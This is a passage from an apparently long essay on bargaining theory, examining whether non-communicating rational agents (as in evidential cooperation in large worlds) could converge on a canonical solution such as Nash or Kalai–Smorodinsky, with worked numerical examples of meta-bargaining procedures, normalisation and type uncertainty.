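However, a bet pays the same whether or not other people notice its colour. In bargaining, if Smith has seen the blackboard and will demand $80, Jones's payoff depends on whether he takes the blackboard into account. Harsanyi's postulate is good advice to Jones only if Smith is following it too. Myerson reports Schelling's answer that any theorist can regard a rule for choosing among equilibria as self-enforcing once everyone accepts it. Myerson also compares a theorist who recommends such a rule to a political leader. Both try to coordinate people's expectations, and people may reasonably ask why they should follow this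 theorist and not another.

The postulate can also lead to poor outcomes. In a game that Myerson uses to explain property rights, two players decide simultaneously whether to claim an indivisible asset. If only one claims it, that player gets 99 and the other gets 0. If both claim it, they fight and each loses 1. If neither does, both get 0. In one equilibrium the first player claims and the second defers, and in another the roles are reversed. These equilibria differ only in which player claims, so a name-independent theory based only on payoffs cannot select between them. If it must select one equilibrium, it has to be the remaining one, in which each player claims with a probability of 99 per cent. They then fight about 98 per cent of the time, and each has an expected payoff of 0.

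A custom that the asset belongs to whoever lives north of the river would do far better. One player would get 99 and the other would get 0, which is no less than it could expect without the custom. If both players could see the same coin toss, they could get the same total and have equal chances of receiving the 99. Silent agents have no such coin, so for them equal treatment and efficiency can conflict.

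Luce and Raiffa had considered a game with a similar structure and concluded that, since every argument for one player's favourite outcome has a counterpart for the other's, "it seems inevitable that we both lose." Schelling replied that the players can avoid this by finding some asymmetry in their situation and using it as a clue, and that a rational player should be willing to take the smaller share if the clue indicates it. This seems right when there is a clue, but agents who do not know where the river is cannot use the custom about it.

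Harsanyi (1966), in *A General Theory of Rational Behavior in Game Situations*, outlined a theory that he said yields a determinate solution for every class of games, and he pursued the same goal in his 1988 book with Selten. According to Innocenti (2005), in *Linking Strategic Interaction and Bargaining Theory*, only Harsanyi's side of the debate was fully developed afterwards. Myerson gives Schelling more credit, tracing Harsanyi's interest in non-cooperative games to a footnote in the 1961 paper, where Harsanyi promised to extend his theory in response to Schelling's criticism. Neither history settles who was right about symmetry. A theory that gives a definite answer is easier to develop mathematically than one that depends on details of the setting, such as blackboards, whether or not rational agents must follow it.

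### A derivation without moral premises

Philosophers have continued the dispute because it matters to contractarianism, the project of deriving morality or justice from what rational, self-interested people would agree to. Contractarians want the terms of this agreement to be impartial, and in the best-known bargaining theories the symmetry axiom makes them impartial.

Thrasher (2013), in *Uniqueness and Symmetry in Bargaining Theories of Justice*, argues that symmetry is a substantive constraint on the outcome and does not follow from rationality. On his account, contractarians need symmetry to select a unique set of rules from many possible bargains, but if they assume it, they can no longer claim that the rules of justice come from rationality alone. His criticism applies both to Gauthier's solution and to theories that use Nash's, so switching from the first to the second, as Gauthier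 did for a time, does not avoid it.

A contractarian who gives up on pure rationality can add an explicitly moral rule, as *Justice as Optimific Bargaining* does. Its rule, a combination of Kantian ethics and utilitarian altruism, equalises the parties' bargaining power and leads to a symmetric solution. This may be a good theory of justice, but it gives no reason for symmetry to an agent that does not already accept the moral rule.

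Thoma (2015), in *Bargaining and the impartiality of the social contract*, derives symmetry without moral assumptions. She says this is possible once we understand that contractarians are asking what rational agents would agree on if they deliberated about how to organise society. Sugden had treated Gauthier's bargainers as players in a coordination game with a fixed end. Thoma objects that this overlooks Gauthier's assumption that bargaining costs nothing. Her derivation concerns what the agents must believe when they reach agreement.

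An argument of this kind needs premises roughly like these:

- Each agent cares only about its own utility, and accepts a division only if it believes that it could not get more by holding out.
- Holding out is free. There is no deadline, and no fixed procedure favours either agent.
- The agents know each other's utilities and know that both are rational. They reach agreement only when their beliefs about which agreements are feasible coincide.
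- In a symmetric problem, any reason for one agent to believe that the other will give way is an equally good reason for the other to believe the same of it.

Suppose Smith proposes 80–20. Jones should accept only if he believes that Smith would never settle for less than $80. But Smith is in the same position as Jones, so if Jones has grounds for that belief, Smith has equal grounds for believing the same about Jones. If both beliefs were right, they could not agree. The equal division is the only one they can reach with matching beliefs, and this conclusion does not rest on any assumption about fairness.

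The argument depends mostly on the premise about equally good reasons, which Schelling would reject. The blackboard gives Jones a reason to think that Smith will insist on $80, but it gives Smith no reason to think that Jones will. A defender can reply that the blackboard loses its influence when the parties lose nothing by holding out, because Jones can ignore it and keep talking. That is a better answer than simply declaring the blackboard irrelevant. But Smith can also keep talking without losing anything, so the reply explains equally well why Jones need not accept $20 and why Smith need not come down from $80.

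Even if the derivation succeeds, it establishes less than a canonical solution requires. Thoma acknowledges in a note that she describes the beliefs agents have when they agree, but does not explain how those beliefs converge or show that they could converge on only one allocation. People who are deliberating can reach matching beliefs through discussion, but agents who cannot communicate have to reach them before either acts. These agents also have only one move, so they are in the kind of fixed-end game that Thoma says Gauthier did not have in mind.

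### When neither agent can speak first

Silence makes equal division more plausible in one respect, because it removes many of the advantages that one party can gain in a negotiation, such as those from walking out or making the first proposal. Schelling describes a room with a turnstile that lets players leave but not return. Whoever records a favourable offer and leaves first wins, since the other can only accept the offer or get nothing. In another example, the players must agree on exactly who gets which of 100 separate objects. If one player has already named 80 objects that would satisfy it, that may be the only proposal they can coordinate on once time runs out, and the other may have to accept it.

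Agents who cannot negotiate also have few outside cues to coordinate on. To coordinate on 80–20 in a symmetric problem, both must identify the same agent as the one who gets 80. Suppose they have no shared history, and each knows only that the other is in exactly the same position. Any rule they both follow will then have them demand the same amount, and the most they can both demand successfully is 50. This is a good argument for equal division, and it does not depend on fairness or on unequal division being irrational. It also makes Harsanyi's postulate more plausible here than it was for Smith and Jones, because agents with nothing else in common may have to rely on the payoffs, whether or not rationality in general requires it.

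Real agents will seldom be in exactly the same position, though. One may have come into existence earlier or control more resources. These facts need not affect the utilities, but if both agents can infer one of them, they could use it in a rule such as "the older agent gets 70 units". Many such rules are possible, and they favour different agents. Equal division has the advantage that an agent using it does not have to guess whether age or resources are supposed to count.

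This advantage can remain even when the agents have considerable doubt about each other. Suppose both agents value units equally, and A suspects that B might follow a rule that entitles B to 70. A could demand 30, which is safe, or 50, which succeeds only if B also demands 50. A should still demand 50 unless it thinks there is more than a 40 per cent chance that B will demand 70. Similarly, A should demand 70 only if it is more than 71 per cent sure that B will defer and demand only 30.

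But A can follow this advice and still end up with nothing. If A thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that B will demand 70, it demands 50, and if its estimate is accurate, there is a 30 per cent chance of breakdown. Because they cannot communicate, neither agent can exploit the other, but B also cannot find out that A has never heard of the rule, so their unequal expectations go uncorrected.

The argument from identical positions also covers fewer cases than the symmetry axiom does in Nash's proof. In the original example, A has linear utility and B has square-root utility, so a rule can treat them differently without using their names. Two such rules are "the agent that is less averse to risk gets 82.4 units" and "both agents get the same fraction of their maximum gain." Both could give equal shares whenever the agents are exactly alike. To rule them out in favour of 66.7–33.3, A and B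 would also need to accept independence of irrelevant alternatives.

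## Whether agents could reason their way to a choice among solutions

Choosing between the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions looks like another bargaining problem, although A and B might accept that rationality permits both and still hope to settle on one by further reasoning. In the 100-unit example, A gets 66.7 units under the Nash solution and 61.8 under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, so A prefers the first and B prefers the second. The difference is only 4.9 units, but if each demands what its preferred solution gives it, both get nothing.

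### The regress

Suppose A and B treat the choice between the two solutions as a bargaining problem, and that the only possible outcomes are the two divisions and lotteries between them. If they use the Nash solution to choose, they get the Nash division, which still has the largest product of gains. If they use the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, they get a lottery with about a 53 per cent chance of the Nash division and a 47 per cent chance of the other. B has the same reason to favour Kalai–Smorodinsky for choosing a rule as for dividing the units, and A has the same reason to favour Nash. They now need a rule for choosing between these methods, and they will disagree about that too. Tossing a fair coin doesn't avoid the problem, because A would do better under either of the other two methods and can ask why a coin should decide.

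Capable agents who judge a rule on its merits, not on what it gives them, can still disagree in good faith: A can defend independence of irrelevant alternatives and B can defend monotonicity. Judging rules this way would stop the regress if the merits were decisive.

Agents might still reason their way to a choice despite the regress. The regress wouldn't matter if the same solution won whatever rules the agents started from. It would also matter little if each new level left less in dispute, so that the agents could soon stop. Theorists have tried to show that each of these conditions holds.

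### Van Damme's procedure

Eric van Damme's *The Nash bargaining solution is optimal* (1986) is the best-known attempt to show that agents would choose one solution over the others. In his model, each agent names a bargaining solution from a class that contains every rule satisfying efficiency, symmetry, scale invariance and risk sensitivity. Risk sensitivity requires, roughly, that an agent not lose when its opponent becomes more risk-averse. Both the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions qualify. If B has square-root utility, Nash gives A 66.7 units and Kalai–Smorodinsky gives A 61.8. Both give A 50 if B values every unit equally.

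The class is large. Van Damme proves that in any problem the outcomes its rules select form an unbroken range. So in the example, for each division that gives A between 61.8 and 66.7 units, at least one rule in the class selects it.

After each agent names a rule, it demands the utility that the rule gives it. If the demands are incompatible, the procedure removes every outcome that gives either agent more than it demanded. The agents then apply the same two rules to the remaining outcomes, and the process repeats.

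Suppose A names the Nash solution and B names Kalai–Smorodinsky. In the first round, A demands 66.7 units and B demands 38.2, which would give B a utility of 6.18. The second round therefore excludes outcomes that give A more than 66.7 or B a utility above 6.18. The Nash division is still allowed and still has the largest product of utilities, so A repeats its demand. But the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution depends on each agent's best possible outcome. B's has fallen by 38 per cent, from 10 to 6.18, and A's by only a third, from 100 to 66.7, so B now demands 35.6 units. In the third round, A's maximum stays the same but B's falls again, so B demands 34.4.

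| Round | A's demand | B's demand | Excess over 100 units |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 66.7 | 38.2 | 4.9 |
| 2 | 66.7 | 35.6 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 66.7 | 34.4 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 66.7 | 33.9 | 0.5 |

The excess roughly halves each time, and the demands approach the Nash division. B makes all the concessions.

Van Damme proved that the Nash solution is the only rule in the class that is an equilibrium in every bargaining problem. If one agent names it, the other cannot get more than its Nash share by naming any other rule in the class. For every other rule, there is some problem in which an agent would gain by switching.

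The next table gives A's and B's units in the example if they can name only these two rules.

| | B names Nash | B names Kalai–Smorodinsky |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A names Nash | 66.7 and 33.3 | 66.7 and 33.3 |
| A names Kalai–Smorodinsky | 61.8 and 33.3 | 61.8 and 38.2 |

A does better by naming Nash whatever B does. B has no such incentive, because it gets 33.3 units either way if A names Nash, and it would get more by naming Kalai–Smorodinsky if A did the same. So the procedure need not lead B to name the Nash solution. It only prevents B from gaining by holding out for something else.

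If A names Kalai–Smorodinsky and B names Nash, each asks for less than the other would have conceded, and 4.9 units go unclaimed. Naeve-Steinweg (1999), in *A note on van Damme's mechanism*, points out that the procedure can be inefficient and proposes a modified version that leads to the same conclusions, so this flaw, at least, looks repairable.

The restriction to one class of rules is a bigger problem. Without any restriction, B could name a rule that gave B all 100 units, and that outcome would survive every round of cuts. Symmetry excludes that rule, but it also excludes every unequally weighted product. Scale invariance excludes the egalitarian and utilitarian solutions, so an agent that thinks the division should depend on who gains more cannot name its preferred rule. *A universal meta bargaining implementation of the Nash solution* (Trockel, 2002) removes the restriction. It lets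 the agents name any bargaining solution, and its procedure still supports the Nash solution for any number of players.

The procedure may also assume too much. It resolves disagreements by removing options, and the Nash solution is the rule that ignores the removal of options nobody chose. Van Damme does not require the agents' rules to satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives, since B may name Kalai–Smorodinsky, which violates it. He also shows that a much weaker axiom, recursivity, can replace independence in Nash's theorem. This improves on assuming independence outright, but agents who rejected independence because they think unchosen options matter would have reason to reject a procedure that deletes those options.

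### Other procedures, other winners

Van Damme's result would stop the regress if every reasonable procedure led to the Nash solution. But Youngsub Chun modified the procedure so that only the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is optimal in van Damme's sense. Chun's version also has defects, including inefficiency, and *Mechanisms supporting the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution* (2003) corrects some of them while still leading to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. A and B therefore cannot choose between the two solutions by rejecting whichever procedure is flawed, since both procedures have repaired versions.

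*A non-cooperative approach to meta-bargaining theory* alters Chun's procedure so that naming the egalitarian solution is the only choice that is always an equilibrium. With the stated utilities, the egalitarian solution would give A 9.5 units. A and B originally disagreed over 4.9 units, but a choice among these three procedures would have them disagree over 57 units.

Another approach keeps the feasible set fixed. *A meta-allocation mechanism in cooperative bargaining* (Anbarci and Yi, 1992) presents the Minimal Agreement Procedure, in which the disagreement point improves at each stage and converges to a point on the Pareto frontier. The outcome is therefore efficient, but it need not be the Nash solution of the original problem.

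In the example, a procedure of this type can lead to a different outcome. Suppose A and B start by securing whatever both proposals would give them, which is 61.8 units for A and 33.3 for B. They then apply their rules again to the remaining 4.9 units, with these amounts as the new disagreement point. The frontier is nearly straight over such a short stretch, so both rules split the remainder about equally, giving A about 64.3 units and B about 35.7. The two results differ by less than a hundredth of a unit. B therefore gains 2.4 units by naming Kalai–Smorodinsky instead of Nash, and would gain more by naming a rule that favoured it further. Moving the disagreement point settles the dispute quickly but rewards biased proposals, an incentive that van Damme's procedure removes.

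Small changes in the rules of a negotiation, like a change of procedure, can change which solution results. *Revising Claims and Resisting Ultimatums in Bargaining Problems* (Spinnewijn and Spinnewyn, 2014) studies players who can revise their claims in search of a compromise or press them in a take-it-or-leave-it offer. The outcome is the Nash solution if the players cannot revise their claims at all, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution if they can make every revision. It is hard to see why rationality would favour either assumption, especially for agents who will never make or revise a claim.

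In *Bargaining via Weber's law* (Bardakhchyan and Allahverdyan, 2024), the outcome depends on the players' psychology. Weber's law holds that people notice a change only if it is large enough in proportion to what they started with. In the model, each player accepts a proportional loss of utility up to some limit. If both limits are 10 per cent, the players make the same proposals as in the alternating-offers model with a 10 per cent risk of breakdown. The players can share what is not in dispute and bargain again over the rest. In one of the paper's examples, the amount left to bargain over falls from 2 units of a resource to 0.21 and then to 0.022.

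As the limits shrink towards zero, the two proposals converge on a weighted Nash solution that favours the less tolerant player. With equal limits, A gets 66.7 units, and if A's limit is half of B's, A gets 80. This is a plausible account of how people haggle, but two strangers could use it only if they knew each other's tolerance for small losses.

Theorists can often construct a procedure for a solution they already have in mind. Goel and Krishnaswamy (2018), in *Implementing the Lexicographic Maxmin Bargaining Solution*, noticed that no known procedure led to the lexicographic maxmin solution, Imai's rule for larger groups, so they built one. It assumes, as is standard in this literature, that any player can take the entire surplus, which neither A nor B can do. Echenique and Núñez (2026), in *Compromise by “multimatum”*, designed a procedure for their own compromise rule. Two players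 take turns proposing sets of options from which the other must choose. A procedure that leads to a solution is therefore weak evidence for that solution, unless there is an independent reason to use the procedure.

Agents could instead compare the solutions directly. Vartiainen (2007) reports that Kim Border and Uzi Segal did this by setting out axioms for an arbitrator's preferences over bargaining solutions, and that their analysis supports the Nash solution. Tatur (2024), in *On bargaining norms as solutions to cost–minimization problems*, asks which outcomes a society could most easily sustain as a norm when people can impose other outcomes at a cost. The answer is the Nash solution, Kalai–Smorodinsky, an equal split of the money or some other rule, depending on what he assumes about the technology for imposing outcomes. Both approaches could inform a choice, but agents could dispute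 the arbitrator's axioms as easily as Nash's, and silent agents have no society whose technology they could examine.

The Nash solution has done well in this literature, especially in Trockel's version, where agents may name any rule. That is some reason to think it would be the most common choice. But A would favour van Damme's procedure and B would favour Chun's, so they would still disagree over the same 4.9 units.

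### Bargaining again over a narrower range

The other hope was that agents would have less to disagree about at each level of the regress. Diffractor's ROSE value, from the 2022 series of posts, is a good test of this because it can select several outcomes in one bargaining problem.

Diffractor designed the ROSE value to resist threats. Suppose Alice finds an action that would gain her $10 and cost Bob $100, and that both get nothing if she doesn't take it. The best total payoff is zero, so there is no cooperative gain to split, but the CoCo value also gives Alice half the $110 difference between their payoffs if she acts. Bob therefore pays her $55 not to act. If the action would cost Bob $1,000, he would pay $505, so Alice gains by finding threats that would hurt Bob more. The ROSE value averages the players' payoffs over the possible orders in which they could take the initiative. It gives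 Alice about $10, the amount she would gain by acting, however much the action would hurt Bob.

Diffractor proved a stronger version of this. If every player has a button that destroys some of another player's utility, up to any fixed limit, the ROSE payoffs do not change. Threats that depend on what the victim does are harder to handle, because they are hard to distinguish from legitimate conditional rewards. Diffractor was openly unsure that the formula was the right one.

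Diffractor extends the ROSE value to games without money in the same way as the CoCo value, using the slope of the Pareto frontier as an exchange rate. A point qualifies if neither player would have to compensate the other at that point's exchange rate. Only the Nash solution qualifies under the CoCo value in a pure bargaining problem, but several points can qualify under the ROSE value, and Alice and Bob may prefer different ones.

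When a commenter pointed out that several points can qualify, Diffractor proposed that the players bargain over those points, and bargain again if several still remained. Every ROSE point gives each player at least what it could expect if a coin toss decided which of them dictated the outcome. The players could use a minimum like this as their new disagreement point, so the next round would start closer to the frontier. Diffractor later found that Harsanyi had also suggested a second round of bargaining over multiple equilibria.

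The 100-unit example shows how fast this happens, even using only the coin-toss guarantee. If a coin toss decides which agent dictates the outcome, A expects 50 units and B expects a utility of 5, which is equivalent to 25 units. That leaves 25 units undecided. In the next round, a dictator must leave the other agent at least the amount already guaranteed, so A could take at most 75 units and B at most 50. The coin toss now guarantees A 62.5 units and B the equivalent of 36.4, leaving only 1.1 units undecided. After one more round, about 0.002 units remain, and A has just over 63.

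The commenter objected that repetition approaches the frontier without reaching it, so the same problem would reappear at a higher level, where one obstinate player could threaten to destroy everything unless it got its favourite point. Diffractor replied that a player who refuses to continue after the third round only brings about that round's disagreement point, which is already close to the frontier. The players could stop after ten rounds and lose almost nothing.

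This is a good answer to the worry about never reaching the frontier, but it is less convincing about obstinacy because it assumes that the earlier rounds bind the players. An agent that rejects the procedure at the start faces the original disagreement point, with all 100 units still at stake. Diffractor accepts that nobody can rule out such an opponent, but says that one can at least act so that the opponent does not gain from its obstinacy.

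Another reader doubted that bargaining over the qualifying points would eliminate any of them, since they might all qualify again. Even then, the disagreement point could improve, which would limit the loss. But Diffractor called the process "my best bad idea" and had not proved that it works in general.

The coin-toss version also shows that fast convergence does not make the result canonical. A gets 63 units, which is neither its Nash share nor its Kalai–Smorodinsky share. An agent that preferred either share would have to be willing to start narrowing this way.

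### Running a procedure in thought

Van Damme's agents each name a rule, and the outcome is calculated from those rules, so the agents do not have to exchange offers. In principle, A and B could do that calculation separately. If both know the problem and both would name the Nash solution, A can work out that it should demand 66.7 units and B that it should demand 33.3.

Something still has to make the agents follow the procedure. Bardakhchyan and Allahverdyan complain that Zeuthen's scheme of concessions and some later schemes need an outside arbiter to force the players through the steps. Silent agents have no arbiter, so each would follow an imagined procedure only because it expects the other to follow the same one.

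That expectation has to include the other agent's proposed solution as well as the procedure. Suppose A and B have both settled on van Damme's procedure. A names Nash, while B names Kalai–Smorodinsky and wrongly believes that A would too. B therefore expects the procedure to end in the first round with a 61.8–38.2 division, and demands 38.2 units. A demands 66.7, so both get nothing. In an actual negotiation, B would have done as well as if it had named Nash, because the later rounds would have reduced its demand. Those rounds can't correct B's demand when each agent has to guess the other's proposal.

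The obvious remedy is common knowledge, which means that both agents know a fact, both know that both know it, and so on without end. If the problem, the procedure and the rules each agent would name are all common knowledge, A and B can safely demand the shares they calculate. Negotiators can get much of this common knowledge from an announcement that both hear, but silent agents have to start with it or infer it.

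They may not need all of it, since A can sensibly demand 66.7 units if it is confident enough that B will demand 33.3. But A has to be confident about what B expects A to demand, not only about which procedure B considers best.

Whether a procedure approaches its result from above or below also matters here. In van Damme's procedure, the demands add up to more than 100 units in every round, so agents who stopped after the fourth round would still get nothing, and they have to calculate the limit itself. The coin-toss version approaches its result from below. If A stopped when it had secured 62.5 units and B went one round further, to about 37, their demands would be compatible and they would waste only about half a unit. That should appeal to agents who are unsure how long the other will keep calculating.

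But both agents would have to use the coin-toss version. If A follows van Damme's procedure and names the Nash solution, while B follows the procedure that secures the undisputed units first, A demands 66.7 units and B demands 35.7. Their demands total 102.4 units, even though each agent has correctly calculated the result of a reasonable procedure. They could each try to avoid this by using the simplest procedure, but this is the argument from simplicity again, applied to procedures instead of solutions.

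## Whether separated agents would be solving the same problem

A bargaining solution assigns an outcome to each problem, so two agents who share a solution will make compatible demands only if they also start from the same problem. A and B do so by stipulation, since both know the size of the stock, both utility functions and what happens if their demands are incompatible. Agents who have never been in contact would have to fill in these details separately. Some are facts that an agent might get wrong, and others are choices about how to describe the situation.

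### Gains or sacrifices

We can judge an offer by how much better it is than no deal, or by how far it falls short of the best deal we could have hoped for. In *A Perspective-Invariant Approach to Nash Bargaining*, Nalebuff recalls a negotiation over $5 million in savings between his company and a partner 2,000 times its size. The partner asked for $4 million, arguing that money mattered less to it, so it needed more to gain as much as his company would from $1 million. His company replied that if money mattered so little to the partner, the partner could easily give up $4 million.

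The Nash solution avoids this dispute if the frontier is a straight line. It doesn't depend on how much each side cares about money, so both ways of counting then lead to an even split. When the frontier bends, they can lead to different splits. In Nalebuff's main example, Abe and Bea are dividing a serving of broccoli. Bea wants all of it, Abe has no use for more than two-thirds, and up to those limits each values every bite equally. If we count gains, Nash's axioms give each of them half. If Abe wanted the whole serving, the problem would be symmetric and they would split it evenly. His smaller appetite only removes options they would not have chosen, so the split stays even.

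Abe and Bea could instead count sacrifices, measured from two-thirds of the serving for Abe and the whole serving for Bea. If they use up the serving and Abe takes no more than he wants, their sacrifices add up to two-thirds of a serving. Equal sacrifices are therefore a third each, which leaves Abe with one-third of the serving and Bea with two-thirds. (The full argument adds some options that are worse for Abe, to make the problem symmetric, and then removes them as irrelevant.) If each uses the method that favors them, with Abe counting gains and Bea counting sacrifices, their demands exceed the serving by a sixth.

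Extending this method to the 100-unit example gives A 55.6 units and B 44.4, the efficient division with the largest product of sacrifices. If A counts gains and demands 66.7 while B counts sacrifices and demands 44.4, their demands exceed the 100 units by 11.1. This excess is more than twice the gap between the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions, even though both agents used Nash's axioms.

Nalebuff traces the conflict to independence of irrelevant alternatives. The argument from gains relies on imaginary options that give Abe more than he wants, and the argument from sacrifices relies on options that leave him worse off than no deal. He would apply the axiom only when removing options leaves both agents' ideals unchanged and no option is worse than disagreement. This weaker axiom allows a range of solutions between the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and the relative utilitarian solution,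 which maximises the sum of utilities after setting each agent's utility to 0 at disagreement and 1 at its ideal. In the 100-unit example, A gets between 61.8 and 75 units.

The solutions at both ends of this range give the same answer whether we count gains or sacrifices. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution lies on the line between the disagreement point and the ideal point, which is the same line whichever point we start from. The relative utilitarian solution maximizes the sum of gains, which also minimizes the sum of sacrifices.

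The Kalai–Smorodinsky and relative utilitarian solutions each need a further axiom to single them out. For Kalai–Smorodinsky, Nalebuff proposes that agents repay help that the helper loses nothing by giving. Abe can let Bea have the third of the serving that he doesn't want, which is worth a third of her maximum utility. Bea repays him by moving away from her ideal until her loss and his gain add up to the same amount, which happens when she has lost 13.3 per cent of her maximum and he has gained 20 per cent of his. They split what remains in dispute in half, and each ends up with 60 per cent of their maximum. The relative utilitarian solution requires a looser symmetry axiom, under which a symmetric problem can have many solutions. If A and B both valued every unit equally, every exact division of the 100 units would qualify, so agents who need a single answer would not get one.

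Agents in a demand game have a better reason to count gains than negotiators arguing about fairness. If their demands clash, they get the disagreement point, while they can almost never both get their ideal. Nalebuff grants this difference but thinks either framing can serve equally well for judging fairness. Capable agents might still agree that the difference makes gains the relevant framing for them. But his criticism of the independence axiom would remain, and agents who accepted that criticism could still be left with a range of 13 units even if they counted only gains.

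### What counts as disagreement

The disagreement point is less obvious outside the demand game. For ECL, a natural choice is the outcome if every agent pursues only its own goals. Nash's 1953 paper instead supports the threat point, where each agent chooses what it would do in a disagreement so as to improve its share of the eventual agreement.

In one of Treutlein's examples, two players get 3 each if both act selfishly, but the second can take an action that lowers its own payoff by 1 and the first player's by 6. If selfish behaviour is the disagreement point, the Nash solution gives both players 4. If the threat point is used instead, which is −3 for the first player and 2 for the second, the Nash solution gives the second player 4.75 and the first 2.5, which is less than the first would get if both acted selfishly.

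Treutlein suspects that threats matter even less in ECL than in ordinary bargaining, but he also argues against the selfish disagreement point. In another example, three players get 5, 5 and 15 by acting selfishly. The first two can get 8 each by cooperating with each other, which leaves the third with at most 5. The first two therefore have no reason to join a compromise that guarantees the third player 15. He leaves the choice of disagreement point as an open problem, so agents who had settled on the Nash solution would still need to choose a disagreement point.

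### Putting utilities on one scale

Oesterheld's rule for ECL maximises the sum of everyone's utilities after rescaling them to equal variance. The rule may not spare agents the choice of a bargaining solution, because they must all use the same weights to reach the Pareto frontier, at least when each agent's own frontier is smooth, as Treutlein's proof assumes.

Suppose Alice has 10 units to spend and Bob has 5. Alice weights their utilities equally, while Bob gives hers a third of the weight of his own. Alice then spends 0.5 units on Bob's goals, and Bob spends 4.5 units on his own goals. Alice's utility is 10, the same as without cooperation, and Bob's is 4. If both had given Alice's utility about 0.45 times the weight of Bob's, each would have spent 2.5 units on Bob's goals. Alice's utility would still have been 10, but Bob's would have been 4.47. Because their weights differ, Alice stops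 spending on Bob's goals when another unit from her would still help him a lot, and Bob keeps spending on them when another unit from him helps much less.

Rescaling of this kind, called normalisation, is supposed to supply the shared weights, but agents can normalise in different ways. Even agents who all equalise variance can get different weights, because variance depends on how likely they take each outcome to be. In the 100-unit example, if we treat every division as equally likely, the sum of the normalised utilities is largest when A gets 62.5 units. If we also include a one-half chance of failure, it is largest when A gets 81.3. If we instead scale each agent's utilities to run from 0 to 1, A gets 75.

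Treutlein rejected variance normalisation because it can leave an agent worse off than without cooperation. A small case with two new agents, Carol and Dan, shows how this can happen. They start with three possible outcomes, which we treat as equally likely. We then add a fourth that is terrible for Carol and does nothing for Dan.

| Outcome | Carol's utility | Dan's utility | Normalised sum, three outcomes | Normalised sum, four outcomes |
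| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No cooperation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both help a little | 1 | 1 | 1.69 | 1.02 |
| Carol helps a lot | −1 | 5 | 1.09 | 1.89 |
| Carol suffers, Dan gains nothing | −4 | 0 | not included | −2.14 |

With three outcomes, the rule selects the one in which both help a little. Adding a fourth outcome, which neither would choose, widens the spread of Carol's utilities. Normalisation therefore shrinks her utilities, so her loss of 1 counts for less and the rule selects the outcome in which she helps a lot. If Dan's list includes the fourth outcome and Carol's does not, they will act on different compromises even though they follow the same rule.

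Variance normalisation has a principled defence. Treutlein reports that MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord showed that it gives everyone equal influence over the result, under fairly strong assumptions of ignorance. He replies that agents always have some beliefs about whether a compromise will benefit them, and that rational agents will decline one they expect to lose from. He would choose the outcome with a bargaining solution and work out the weights afterwards. That avoids Carol's problem, but it again requires choosing between bargaining solutions.

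### Not knowing the other agent's values

Separated agents also have to guess each other's values and options. Game theorists usually model this uncertainty with Harsanyi's concept of a type, a full description of what an agent privately knows, including what it wants and can do. Each agent knows its own type and assigns probabilities to the other's possible types.

Harsanyi and Selten extended the Nash solution to such cases in 1972. Their version, which Treutlein adapts for ECL, treats each possible type as a separate party. It maximises the product of the types' expected gains, each raised to the power of that type's prior probability. These exponents have the advantage that splitting a type into two identical ones with the same total probability doesn't change the outcome.

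Suppose that B has square-root utility with probability p and otherwise has linear utility, as A does. A doesn't know B's type, so it has to make a single demand, x. Either type of B does best to demand the remaining 100 − x units. The solution maximises x × (√(100 − x))ᵖ × (100 − x)¹⁻ᵖ, so A demands 100/(2 − p/2) units. This is 66.7 if B certainly has square-root utility, 50 if B certainly has linear utility, and 57.1 if the two are equally likely.

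Roger Myerson's 1984 extension handles the probabilities differently. An agent's choices depend only on how likely it thinks each situation is, multiplied by how much it cares about outcomes in that situation. Suppose A gives each of B's two types a probability of one half and cares equally about each unit in both cases. A would make the same choices if we described it as giving B's square-root type a probability of only 0.2, but caring four times as much about each unit if B is that type. Yet this redescription changes A's share under Harsanyi and Selten's solution from 57.1 to 52.6 units. Myerson made it an axiom that such a redescription must not change the solution, which extends the idea behind scale invariance. He also restricted the solution to agreements under which no type would gain by posing as another. That restriction matters when the parties report their types, which silent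 agents never do. Agents who all favoured the Nash solution would therefore still have at least two versions of it to choose from when they were unsure about each other.

Treutlein assumes a common prior, meaning that all agents start from the same probabilities over types and differ only because each then learns its own type. The common prior supplies the exponents in Harsanyi and Selten's product. It also lets each agent work out what the others expect to gain. Without it, two agents might not calculate the same feasible set, because the utilities in that set are expectations. Treutlein considers the assumption a good starting point but is unsure how far ECL breaks down without it. He thinks relaxing it could reduce the gains from trade or undermine the analysis completely.

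The 100-unit example shows one way separated agents can end up solving different problems. Suppose A thinks B's two types are equally likely, but B believes that A gives the square-root type a probability of 0.2. A demands 57.1 units. B expects A to demand 52.6, so B demands 47.4. The demands total more than 100 units, so both get nothing, even though each knows its own utility function and the size of the stock, and both use the same version of the same solution. If B had instead believed that A's probability was 0.8, B would have demanded 37.5, leaving 5.4 units unclaimed.

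Treutlein points out that the Nash solution is continuous in the feasible set and the disagreement point, so slight errors in describing the problem change its recommendation only slightly. This helps little in the demand game, where demands that exceed the stock by even a fraction of a unit fail completely. It helps more in ECL. Under the Nash solution, Alice and Bob would each spend 1.85 units on Bob's goals. If Alice spent 1.7 and Bob spent 2 because they had slightly different models, Alice would still get 11.3 and Bob would lose only about 0.003. They don't need to match each other exactly, though large differences in belief would still leave them worse off.

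### Whether capable agents would find the same description

A defender of a canonical solution can reply that sufficiently capable agents would also converge on the description of the problem. This is fairly convincing where the agents can weigh the same arguments, as in the choice between gains and sacrifices, but less so where the description depends on evidence. Suppose A knows only that B once preferred 60 units for certain to a coin toss for all 100. That choice fits square-root utility, but it also fits linear utility, since the toss is worth only 50 units on average. The Nash solution gives A 66.7 units if B's utility is square-root and 50 if it is linear, and A cannot tell which applies by thinking harder about that one choice.

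In *Weak identifiability and its consequences in strategic settings*, Clifton calls a model unidentifiable when the data cannot distinguish it from other candidates, and sees this as one obstacle to agents forming accurate beliefs about each other. Agents in ECL are in a somewhat better position because they do not need to identify a particular partner. In a very large population, only how common each type is matters, and capable civilisations might estimate these proportions from similar science. But each has only itself as a clear example of a civilisation, and Treutlein thinks it plausible that each would consider its own type more likely than others.

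Agreeing on a description can become a bargaining problem. *Bargaining over a common categorisation* (2015) models two agents who categorise the world differently and negotiate a shared scheme. When their initial disagreement is focused, the negotiation is zero-sum. A and B would face a similar conflict over whether to count gains or sacrifices.

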